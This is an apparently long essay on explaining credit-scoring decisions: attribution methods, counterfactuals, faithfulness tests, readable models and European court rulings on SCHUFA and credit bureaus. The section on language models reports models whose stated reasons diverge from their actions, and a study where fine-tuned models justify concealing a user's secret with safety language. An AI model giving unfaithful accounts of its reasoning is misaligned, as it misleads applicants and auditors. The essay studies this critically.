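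Both explanations are accurate, so a lender that gives only one should state the comparison behind it. "Compared with an applicant who earns €50,000, has no arrears and has been at one address for five years" is short enough for a letter. The lender should also set its rule for choosing the reference case before it sees the refusals. Barocas and colleagues warn that choosing which factors to disclose gives a company a lot of power, and a lender that didn't want to defend its use of addresses could avoid doing so by picking the reference case that scores 510.

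The lender must choose a case to compare the applicant with, because there is no neutral one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data about people rarely have a neutral case, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the attribution. Zero is a natural value for arrears, for example, but hardly any loan applicants have an income of zero.

### Linked inputs and impossible applicants

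Changing inputs separately can produce applications that nobody could submit. Suppose an applicant owes €800 on a credit card with a €1,000 limit, so credit use is 80 per cent, and the reference case owes €300 on a €1,500 limit. Mixing the two could give a balance of €800, a limit of €1,500 and credit use of 80 per cent, which is arithmetically impossible. The model will still return a score, and the explanation will partly depend on it, but nothing in the model's training shows what that score should be. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid the problem by changing balance, limit and credit use together as a single block, but they can then attribute a gap only to the block, not to the balance or the limit separately.

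Methods that add random noise to an application are particularly prone to creating impossible applicants. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) generated artificial people from US census records by adding noise to five inputs, including age, working hours and capital gains. About 73 per cent broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between the inputs did no better. Burger also tried drawing whole records from similar real people, which can't produce an impossible person. In a separate experiment, changing the sampling method changed the effects in the surrogate model without much changing how well it imitated the original model, so a practitioner couldn't rely on a good match to choose a sampling method.

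Another way Shapley values can avoid unrealistic mixtures is for the practitioner to average the model's output over people who match the applicant on the inputs that are present, instead of taking absent inputs from a reference case. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way, although their practical methods often treat inputs as independent to simplify the calculation.

The averaging can give a share to an input the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but all seven still received shares. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an unused input receives as large a share as the used input it is correlated with.

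The averaging method could seriously mislead loan applicants. Suppose a lender's model uses time at address but ignores age, which is also in the lender's records, and older people have usually lived at their addresses for longer. The method could then give age a share of the score, and a young applicant would conclude that the model had marked them down for being young. That share might interest a researcher studying whether time at address acts as a stand-in for age. But an account of how the model calculated the score should give age no share, as baseline Shapley does. A lender should therefore disclose how it treats linked inputs and which reference case it used.

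### Changes a person can make

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to inputs, but people can change those inputs only through their actions, and one action often changes several. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income, which also resets their length of employment to zero.

The worked example has the same problem. With no arrears and an income of €47,500, the applicant would score 500. But if earning that much means moving to another city, the time at the address drops to zero and the score to 490, so the lender refuses again. If the applicant instead stays at the same address for another year and clears the arrears, an income of €45,000 would be enough.

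Recent work on "recourse", meaning ways for a person to get a better decision, tries to build in such limits. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) calls a counterfactual feasible only if it leaves certain inputs unchanged, changes others only in permitted directions (age can only increase), and respects the causal links between inputs. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the simplest causal model for recourse as one that treats inputs as independent. That assumption fails when the applicant moves house for a job.

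A suggested change can be realistic in general but not for this applicant. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) measures plausibility by how closely a suggested profile resembles real data, and notes that this doesn't measure personal effort. Many people earn €72,500, but the applicant would need a raise of more than 80 per cent to earn that much. The applicant could also reach ten years at one address, as many people do, but that would take nine more years, and by then the lender will almost certainly have replaced the model.

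A lender rarely knows which changes an applicant could manage, and Barocas and colleagues observe that it would have to pry further into people's lives to find out. It is better to offer several options, so the applicant can decide whether to look for more income or stay put for three years, knowing that both also require clearing the arrears. This has a limit, because a lender that answers enough such questions will eventually reveal its model.

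Which inputs a search should vary also depends on what the explanation is for. A search meant to give advice should hold race and sex fixed, since nobody should be told to change them, but a search for discrimination should vary them. If Wachter and colleagues had held race fixed for the law students, they would have produced more sensible advice but missed the evidence of bias.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal links out of their method. One of their reasons is that people also use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. Counterfactuals are more reliable for this purpose than as advice about the future, because correcting a mistaken entry changes nothing else about the applicant. If the account in arrears belongs to somebody else with the same name, the lender can correct that entry, and the new score is 470. The correction alone won't get the loan, but the applicant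 now needs only €7,500 more income or three more years at the address.

### The model and the world

Clearing the arrears adds 100 points, but it doesn't necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay. An applicant who borrows from a relative to clear them gains the same 100 points but still owes the same total. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual to a statement about what someone believes, which can be true even if the belief is false. If someone trusts a person only because that person is a Capricorn, the star sign correctly explains the trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, an accurate explanation of a credit model may describe a pattern that is silly or unfair. Checking that an explanation is accurate requires separate tests.

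Sudjianto and Burakov use Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to the difference between two scores. Their separate "conditional weight of evidence" measures how much evidence an input adds about default once the rest of the record is known. Suppose people with a certain record default 10 per cent of the time, and those among them who use credit as heavily as the applicant default 20 per cent of the time. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The evidence that credit use adds is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81.

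An input can contribute a lot to the score but add little evidence. If a lender records the same missed payment in two fields, neither field adds information once the other is known, but in a model that uses both, each may account for a large share of the gap in scores between refused and passing applicants. In the simulation, that gap averaged 1.48 in log odds, and credit balances, limits and use together contributed 0.42 of it. When all the other inputs were already known, learning these added an average of only 0.19 in log odds to the evidence of default.

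If a model read a seasonal worker's missing wages as zero, an expert can fill in the missing months, run the application again and show that the lender would have approved it. This is strong evidence about the model, and the worker needs nothing more to ask for a new decision. If the worker also challenges the lender's policy, the lender has to find out whether people with irregular wages repay less often. That requires repayment records, which the lender doesn't have for the people it refused.

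## Whether these explanations are true to the model

The seasonal worker's corrected score is a fact about the model. Most explanations summarize many such facts, and a summary can sound sensible while misdescribing the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did.

Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility, stability and usefulness. If a lender told every refused applicant that their income was too low, many would find the explanation plausible, and it would be stable because it never changed, but it would be false for anyone the model refused because of arrears. A faithful explanation can also be of little use. The one for the refused applicant in the previous section correctly put arrears first but did not show how to get the loan.

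### How to test an explanation

The most direct test is to change the inputs an explanation names as important and see how much the output changes. Here are the results for that applicant, who scored 370 and needed 500.

| Input | Shapley share of the gap | Gain in score from giving only this input its reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | −80 | +100 |
| Address | −60 | +80 |
| Income | −40 | +40 |

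The explanation meets one criterion for faithfulness, because it puts the inputs in the right order. It fails two others, because its shares do not predict the size of each change and changing the top reason would not reverse the decision. Shanklin and colleagues address this kind of disagreement among criteria. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore say which criterion it meets.

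Altering inputs can create applicants who could not exist, so some researchers retrain the model instead. They remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, train a new model without them, and measure how much accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 as "remove and retrain". According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), the test showed that many popular methods estimated the importance of inputs no better than chance, and the ranking of the methods varied by dataset. But the new model may make up for a missing input by relying on a related one, so the test is better at showing which information the data contain than why a particular trained model refused someone.

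Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose workings they know, such as a short formula. This catches gross errors, but success on a simple formula is weak evidence that the method will work on a neural network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, but problems arise with nonlinear models.

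Many explanation methods rely on samples, so repeating an explanation tests for random error. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) applied Kernel SHAP repeatedly to the same neural network, which had 30 inputs. With 50 background records standing in for absent inputs, the ranking was unstable for 11 per cent of the 435 pairs of inputs. With 200 records, the figure fell to 4 per cent, so a lender can mostly fix this problem by using more computation.

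The last common test compares the explanations of similar cases. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues warned that a simple local model can give opposite explanations depending on the range of inputs it covers. But explanations of similar cases should sometimes differ. If the refused applicant had lived at the address for two years instead of one, the 40-point deduction would not apply, and the share for arrears would be −60 instead of −80. A method that hid this difference would be more stable but less faithful.

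### When methods disagree

Different methods of explaining the same decision often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

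The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on public data. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, which have 20 inputs. On both datasets, it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. In a separate online survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

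More recent work helps explain the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so disagreement is to be expected. It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, and then comparing how they fill in absent inputs. A conflict that remains after these checks is informative. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods treat linked inputs and joint effects, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree.

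The 2022 results show that "why was this person refused?" is too vague a question for software to answer, not that five of the six methods must have been wrong. The survey result is still worrying, because a data scientist who picks a favourite method also picks the reasons given for the applicant's refusal. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, a danger that *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses.

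### What a feature attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit, which better software cannot remove, on explanation methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. Both SHAP and integrated gradients have these properties. Integrated gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along the path from the reference case to the actual one.

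The credit example shows the idea behind the proof. Income's share was −40, or 4 points for each €1,000 between the applicant's €40,000 and the reference person's €50,000. Suppose a different model treats arrears and address in the same way, but subtracts 2 points for each €1,000 of income between €40,000 and €42,000 and adds 5.5 points for each €1,000 from there to €50,000. The total difference is still 40 points (−4 + 44), so income's share is still −40. A raise of €1,000 would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second, but nobody could tell from the attribution which would happen.

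The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone sees only an input's share and uses any rule they like to guess whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. Let a be the rule's lowest success rate among models where the output rises, and b its lowest success rate among models where it falls. Then

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and no rule is guaranteed to do better than that. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model responds to the input at all.

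This result concerns the worst case and assumes that the input varies continuously, the reference data include values away from the applicant's, and the family of possible models is flexible enough to include ones like the second model above. It does not apply to linear models, or to a model built so that a higher income can never lower the score, because the lender already knows the direction of the effect.

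Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and compared the result with the effect they would expect from the attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

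People use Shapley values to answer this question, though a defender of SHAP can fairly reply that they were never meant for it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patients' survival.

The theorem still holds, but later papers sometimes misreport it. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though SHAP has both. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews more cases of misleading SHAP scores and criticizes the tool's continued growth in popularity despite them.

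Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until the answer is clear. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. The test would detect a real effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A refused applicant who wants to know whether €1,000 more would help needs only one query.

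### Equally good models with different reasons

An explanation can be faithful to the lender's model and still depend on an accident. Suppose that applicants' salaries and bonuses rise and fall together, so a model can predict default equally well by relying mainly on either. One training run produces a model that relies on salary, and another produces one that relies on bonuses. Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking of inputs with three properties:

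- It is faithful, so it puts salary first for one model and bonuses first for the other.
- It is stable, so it gives the same order for both models.
- It is complete, so it always puts one input above the other.

No ranking can have all three. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer.

To measure how often the problem arises, they also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random starting numbers. In 68 per cent of the datasets, at least one pair of linked inputs swapped places in more than a tenth of the models. The figure was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 per cent for the rest.

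In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the models used five linked kinds of pay, including salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated inputs. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. A lender could avoid this switch by reporting all kinds of pay as "income", which would also make more sense to most applicants.

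Instability requires inputs that are both linked and similarly important, and real credit data do not always contain such pairs. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 loan records from Lending Club, an American lender. Age and length of credit history were closely linked, but age counted about three times as much, so it always ranked higher.

These results do not show that any explanation was false. A lender with one frozen model and an exact method will always give an applicant the same reason. But the applicant may fairly object that the reason reflects a random number as well as their finances.

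One remedy is to average over many models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that combining models made their explanations agree more. Caraker and colleagues averaged the explanations of their 25 simulated credit models, which gave every refused applicant a stable top reason, although some kinds of pay were tied for 12.3 per cent of them. But if one model refuses the applicant and 25 supply the reasons, the letter explains the average of the 25 models instead of the model that made the decision. The lender should therefore base the decision on the models' average score as well. If the Shapley values all use the same reference case, their average is exactly the Shapley explanation of that score.

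The explanation can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same yes-or-no prediction about the same case. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, their SHAP rankings differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Rankings were much more similar between models of the same type than between models of different types. In one illustration, two models class the same defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

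Two models can refuse the same applicant but calculate different scores, such as 370 and 490. If one model makes a joint deduction for arrears and a recent move, a linear model has to spread that deduction over separate inputs. The explanations of the two models may therefore differ, with each faithful to its own model.

If several models are equally accurate, a lender cannot say that the data forced it to use the one that penalises frequent moves, so its choice is harder to defend as purely technical. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that some equally accurate models may discriminate less than others, and that lenders, employers and landlords in the United States may have a duty to look for them. A supervisor can ask how many models the lender compared, and what it compared besides accuracy.

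### Language models that state their reasons

A language model that refuses a loan application can also write a fluent reason for the refusal, but that reason is more output from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached the decision. A tester can check by changing the application. If the stated reason is a missed payment, the tester can delete the missed payment and see whether the model still refuses, running the application several times if the output varies at random. The tester can also change a detail missing from the stated reason, such as the applicant's name. If the decision changes but the stated reason is still the missed payment, the reason left out something that affected the decision. When a model writes out its reasoning before it decides, the tester can edit the reasoning and see whether the decision changes accordingly.

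In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes the reasons models give. They gave three language models, each with between 9 and 12 billion parameters, extra training on everyday rules about fairness and cheating. One copy of each model learned the rules as people had written them, and another learned reversed, self-interested versions. They then put the models in 100 dilemmas. In half, an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In the rest, an administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment.

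Models trained on the reversed rules justified their choices by self-interest, such as avoiding bad consequences, whereas the original models had appealed to safety and openness. They still used some of the language of safety, defending concealment with phrases like "setting boundaries." Across all three models, the chosen action and the stated reason diverged systematically. Instructions at the start of a session could suppress the new pattern or bring it out.

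The experiment did not test whether a stated reason had any effect on the choice. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the dispute about faithfulness but argue that it matters less for accountability, because a forum judges the explanation it receives, not a hidden process. They say that even a reason made up afterwards is evidence of what training has taught a model to prioritise.

That is a good argument for keeping the reasons, since an auditor who saw them change after an update would know to investigate, but a poor one for sending them to applicants. An applicant who spends a year fixing a problem that played no part in the refusal is worse off than one who was given no reason. Under Bovens's definition the bank gives the account, so it has to check that the model's explanation is true before repeating it. It also has to record the model's instructions, because different instructions might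 have produced a different reason.

### Looking inside the model

Queries can show that a model's score depends on certain transactions, but not what the model computes from them. This is a serious gap for a network like Nubank's, which works from raw transactions. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes techniques, pioneered by Anthropic among others, that isolate the parts of a neural network responsible for particular behaviour. In a credit model, engineers might find an internal quantity that rises when someone has recently moved house. They could hold it at zero and see whether the applicant is still refused. Finding such a quantity could also help them anticipate problems with applicants nobody has thought to test.

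But Buijsman cautions that such changes can misfire, as some of the parameter edits described earlier did. The label "recently moved house" is itself an explanation, so it may also be unfaithful and needs the same kinds of test. An applicant without access to the parameters can't make these changes or run these tests. Nothing measured inside the model can show whether it is fair to count moving house against someone, or who at the bank decided to accept the risk.

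### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If a lender's model is a short table of points, the table is the explanation, so nobody has to check whether a separate summary is faithful to the model.

Buijsman cites four papers from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear trade-off between readability and accuracy, although the usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) says that logistic regression and decision trees remain competitive and widely used in credit scoring, though the study it cites for this dates from 2015. Nubank's transformer did improve on the bank's older model, but that comparison does not settle whether readable models are less accurate,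 because a person may not have been able to read the older model even though its inputs were understandable.

A lender cannot know that it needs a complex model until it has trained a readable one on the same records and compared the two, because the loss in accuracy differs between lenders. Suppose the complex model would refuse 800 of 10,000 borrowers who had repaid, and the readable one would refuse 820 while approving the same number of defaulters. Twenty more people would be refused a loan they deserved, but everyone refused could check the calculation, and some of the 820 would find an error in their file and get the loan after all. Many people would accept that exchange, though they might not if the readable model refused 1,200.

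Readable models also have limits. Caraker and colleagues show that Lasso, a method that simplifies linear models by dropping inputs, gives all the weight to one of two correlated, equally informative inputs and none to the other. The result is easy to read, but the choice of input is arbitrary. A readable health algorithm that predicted cost would also have underestimated how ill Black patients were. For photographs or free text, there may be no readable model that works well.

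### Justifying a system without explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) support readable models where feasible. Otherwise, they want organisations to justify their systems and stop trying to explain them. They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man gives blood because he wants a free test for a disease he may have. His motive explains what he did, but it doesn't justify putting other patients at risk when he could have gone to his doctor.

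Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to a decision, but cannot. A justification doesn't have to provide them. If a patient asks why he is low on the waiting list for a kidney, the hospital should show that the order is defensible, given how much each patient needs a transplant, how likely it is to succeed, and which characteristics, such as race, must never count. People have to write this justification because a program cannot calculate which moral considerations matter. Babic and colleagues compare it to an appeal, in which a higher court assesses the reasons in a judge's written opinion rather than what really moved the judge.

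Other writers require only that a system be reliable enough. Medicine offers some support for this view. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown it was effective. The study by Obermeyer and colleagues is perhaps the best evidence for judging systems by their results, since the researchers found the bias without using feature attribution.

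For a refused applicant, though, a justification depends on facts about the model. "We refuse people who are behind on their payments because they default more often" may be an excellent reason, but it justifies a particular refusal only if arrears led to it. Babic and colleagues imagine an otherwise fair system for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system doesn't always lead people to trust it. It also shows how a hospital could sincerely justify a system that is unfair. Few patients drive such cars, so a hospital that looked only at overall results could easily miss the rule.

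Validation has a further limit when an organisation claims to measure something it cannot observe. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts it in a formula. Let o be everything the lender records, including repayments, and z a hidden trait, such as how responsible a borrower is. Then

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where q is a theory of how the trait relates to the records. Any theory can replace q without changing p(o), so the records cannot show which theory is right, and more records of the same kind won't help. A model may predict default very well, but its accuracy cannot show whether people with low scores are irresponsible or have been unlucky. The lender can defend the prediction by testing it. It should not tell applicants anything about their character.

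Validation also does little for someone whose case is an exception. Knowing that the model is right 92 per cent of the time does not help an applicant whose file contains another person's debt. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that complaints work as "fire alarms" for faulty systems, and that people cannot complain meaningfully about a decision they do not understand. A lender therefore needs validation to defend its policy and at least a tested counterfactual to explain a decision to an individual applicant.

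### Leaving the reasons to people

Buijsman agrees that good outcomes matter but argues that an accurate model is not enough to produce them, because people usually make the final decision. In one experiment he cites, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help. With advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job applications using software. Those whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

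Buijsman concedes that showing people explanations such as feature attributions or counterfactuals has made little or no difference in most studies, though explanations designed for a particular task have done better in a few. He therefore mainly proposes giving AI a different role, so that the people who make the final decision can explain it without referring to the model.

He gives three examples. A system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run next, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results. In a Swedish breast screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and a woman had further tests if either flagged something suspicious. A health insurer's software pays straightforward claims, and employees assess all the others without AI.

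The insurer's arrangement would suit a lender well. The model would approve anyone who scored at least 500, and loan officers would decide the rest from written criteria, without seeing the score. The officers could then give reasons for every refusal. If they handled 30,000 of 100,000 applications a year and spent 20 minutes on each, they would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. A lender of that size could afford this, though the expense would be real.

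The officers might predict default less accurately than the model, and Buijsman admits that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. The officers would also know that the model had approved none of the applications on their desks, which might make them too ready to refuse. The lender could counter this by mixing in some unmarked applications that the model would have approved.

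The model would also still determine who gets money within minutes and who waits for an officer. If it sent seasonal workers to officers far more often than other people with similar repayment records, the seasonal workers would wait longer for the same loan, and the officer who approved it could not tell them why they had waited. The lender would have to test the sorting for such differences, just as it would test a model that refused people outright.

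## What the person affected must be told

A refused applicant who wants to know why has to ask whoever holds the reasons, and European courts took years to settle who that is. The main rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which credit bureaus and regulators at first interpreted narrowly.

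### The bank and the credit bureau

In July 2018 someone applied to TeamBank, a German lender, for a loan of €5,000. TeamBank asked SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, for a score and received 85.96 per cent. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. According to the trade publication PPC Land, SCHUFA had no record of the applicant missing a payment. If the score is read as a probability of repayment, about one in seven similar borrowers would default, but someone used to exam marks might think 85.96 per cent was a good result.

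The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and got a list of the types of data it uses in general. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks often referred people in this position to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

The applicant complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA, and then sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* that it could. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the score counts as the decision if it is decisive for what a third party then does, such as granting a loan. Credit scoring of this kind is therefore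 unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

The ruling places the duty to explain on the organisation that can carry it out. TeamBank could tell the applicant that the score was low, but only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score of 85.96. But applicants had to show that the score was decisive, which was difficult because they could not see how the bank had used it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

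The next case was about what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

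An Austrian federal court found that the bureau had told the customer too little. The bureau disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to act. The customer went to a second court, which appointed an expert to work out what the bureau should disclose. This included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The bureau would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

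In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A credit bureau can't satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason to refuse. The court suggested that, for credit profiles, a national court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different data.

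That suggestion is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. But a counterfactual is not enough by itself, because the court also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. The lender in the worked example could truthfully tell its applicant, "With an income of €72,500 you would have got the loan." The applicant would not learn that the system also used the account in arrears and the recent move, so any mistake in the arrears record would go uncorrected.

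The words "actually applied" matter at least as much as the suggestion about changed data. An explanation that misdescribes the model doesn't meet the standard, however reasonable or clear it sounds. A lender that has a language model write its reasons for refusal, and sends them out without testing them against the decision, misleads people and takes a legal risk.

The bureau had claimed trade secrecy. The Court of Justice held that a company which thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A country can't decide the result in advance, as Austria had done with a rule that generally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk. This is a sensible compromise, though it means someone refused a €10 contract may need a regulator's help to find out whether the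 explanation is true.

### Factors in order of influence

With this guidance, the court in Wiesbaden could finally decide the TeamBank case. PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November 2025, while a digest by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland gives 19 December. Either way, the applicant had waited more than seven years for a ruling on a €5,000 loan. Under the judgment, SCHUFA has to

- identify which categories of the applicant's data it actually used, and say whether information about the neighbourhood affected the score
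- rank the factors by influence, starting with the one that mattered most
- explain why those factors help to predict whether someone will pay
- explain how changes to individual data would alter the score
- say why 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk.

The person affected must be told more than how scoring works in general, though SCHUFA may keep its formulas, coefficients and comparison groups secret. The court was skeptical of SCHUFA's wider claim to secrecy because the company had by then announced a new score with points that people can add up themselves. The new score uses 12 published criteria, down from more than 250 possible factors.

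The court was not persuaded by TeamBank's argument that the score was only one of several considerations, such as income and existing debts. TeamBank requested the score for every application, from a scorecard built specially for this loan product because the standard ones did not predict defaults among its customers well enough. It therefore presumably relied on the score.

A ranking depends on the reference case, so SCHUFA could comply with the judgment and still have some choice about what to rank first. Explaining the effect of each change separately can also mislead people like the applicant who scored 370, for whom neither clearing the arrears nor living three more years at the address would have been enough alone.

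The judgment was formally against the Hessian authority, which must act against SCHUFA but can choose how. The court allowed an appeal, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

### An explanation only after a refusal

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, answered one question more narrowly and another more generously. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of the four cases. A man asked SCHUFA for his data in 2023 and received a letter with a table of all the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year. The scores sent to a single bank put the probability that he would pay at anything from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter didn't explain the difference.

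An appeal court in Dresden had ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to tell a claimant how it weighted the most influential criteria, and had considered it irrelevant whether any score had harmed him. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed and sent all four cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. It held that a score seriously affects someone only if a third party relied mainly on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Without that effect, there is no automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and so no right to an explanation. Nobody has a right to an explanation of SCHUFA's "base score" either if, as SCHUFA says, it sends that score only to the person concerned.

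The court was more generous about proof. An applicant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company or an affiliated one made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason for the decision, unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on this. Suppose SCHUFA sends a score to a phone company on Monday and the company refuses a contract on Tuesday. SCHUFA might rebut the presumption by showing that the company refuses everyone who, like the applicant, has no German bank account.

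Six German appeal courts had demanded more from applicants. SCHUFA had also argued that the law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court replied that this duty is not evidence of how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to a lender that says its officers reviewed every refusal.

When an applicant has this right, SCHUFA must explain how it decided whether each type of data counts as a plus or a minus, how it weights the types against one another, and anything obviously puzzling, such as scores that differ tenfold. A list of data types marked with pluses and minuses is not enough. The court also rejected a general claim of trade secrecy, which Rijo (2026) treats as the main news in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. SCHUFA celebrated the reversal of the Dresden judgments.

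Hubrig argues that the court has turned a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage after the event. People would have to lose a flat because of a low score before they could find out why it was low. The court's position has a reasonable defence. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest a decision, and someone who has not been refused anything has no decision to contest. People can also still ask a bureau at any time for the data it holds about them, so they can look for mistakes before they apply for anything.

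Checking the data doesn't reveal how a correct entry affects the decision. Someone planning to move house before applying for a mortgage might want to know that a recent move lowers their score, but would have no way to find out until the bank refused. An explanation at that point can help with the next application, but the house may have gone to another buyer.

### What the new German law adds

A new German provision on scoring took effect a month later, on 20 November 2026. It is section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, and its text appears in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). It uses the exception in Article 22 for decisions that a national law authorises. In return, organisations that create these scores must, when someone asks, disclose

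- the personal data and criteria they used
- the weighting of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most
- how much the particular score tells (its *Aussagekraft*)
- the scores they have produced and who received them.

They must keep the necessary information for a year. People can contest a decision based on such a score, give their own view, and have a human decide.

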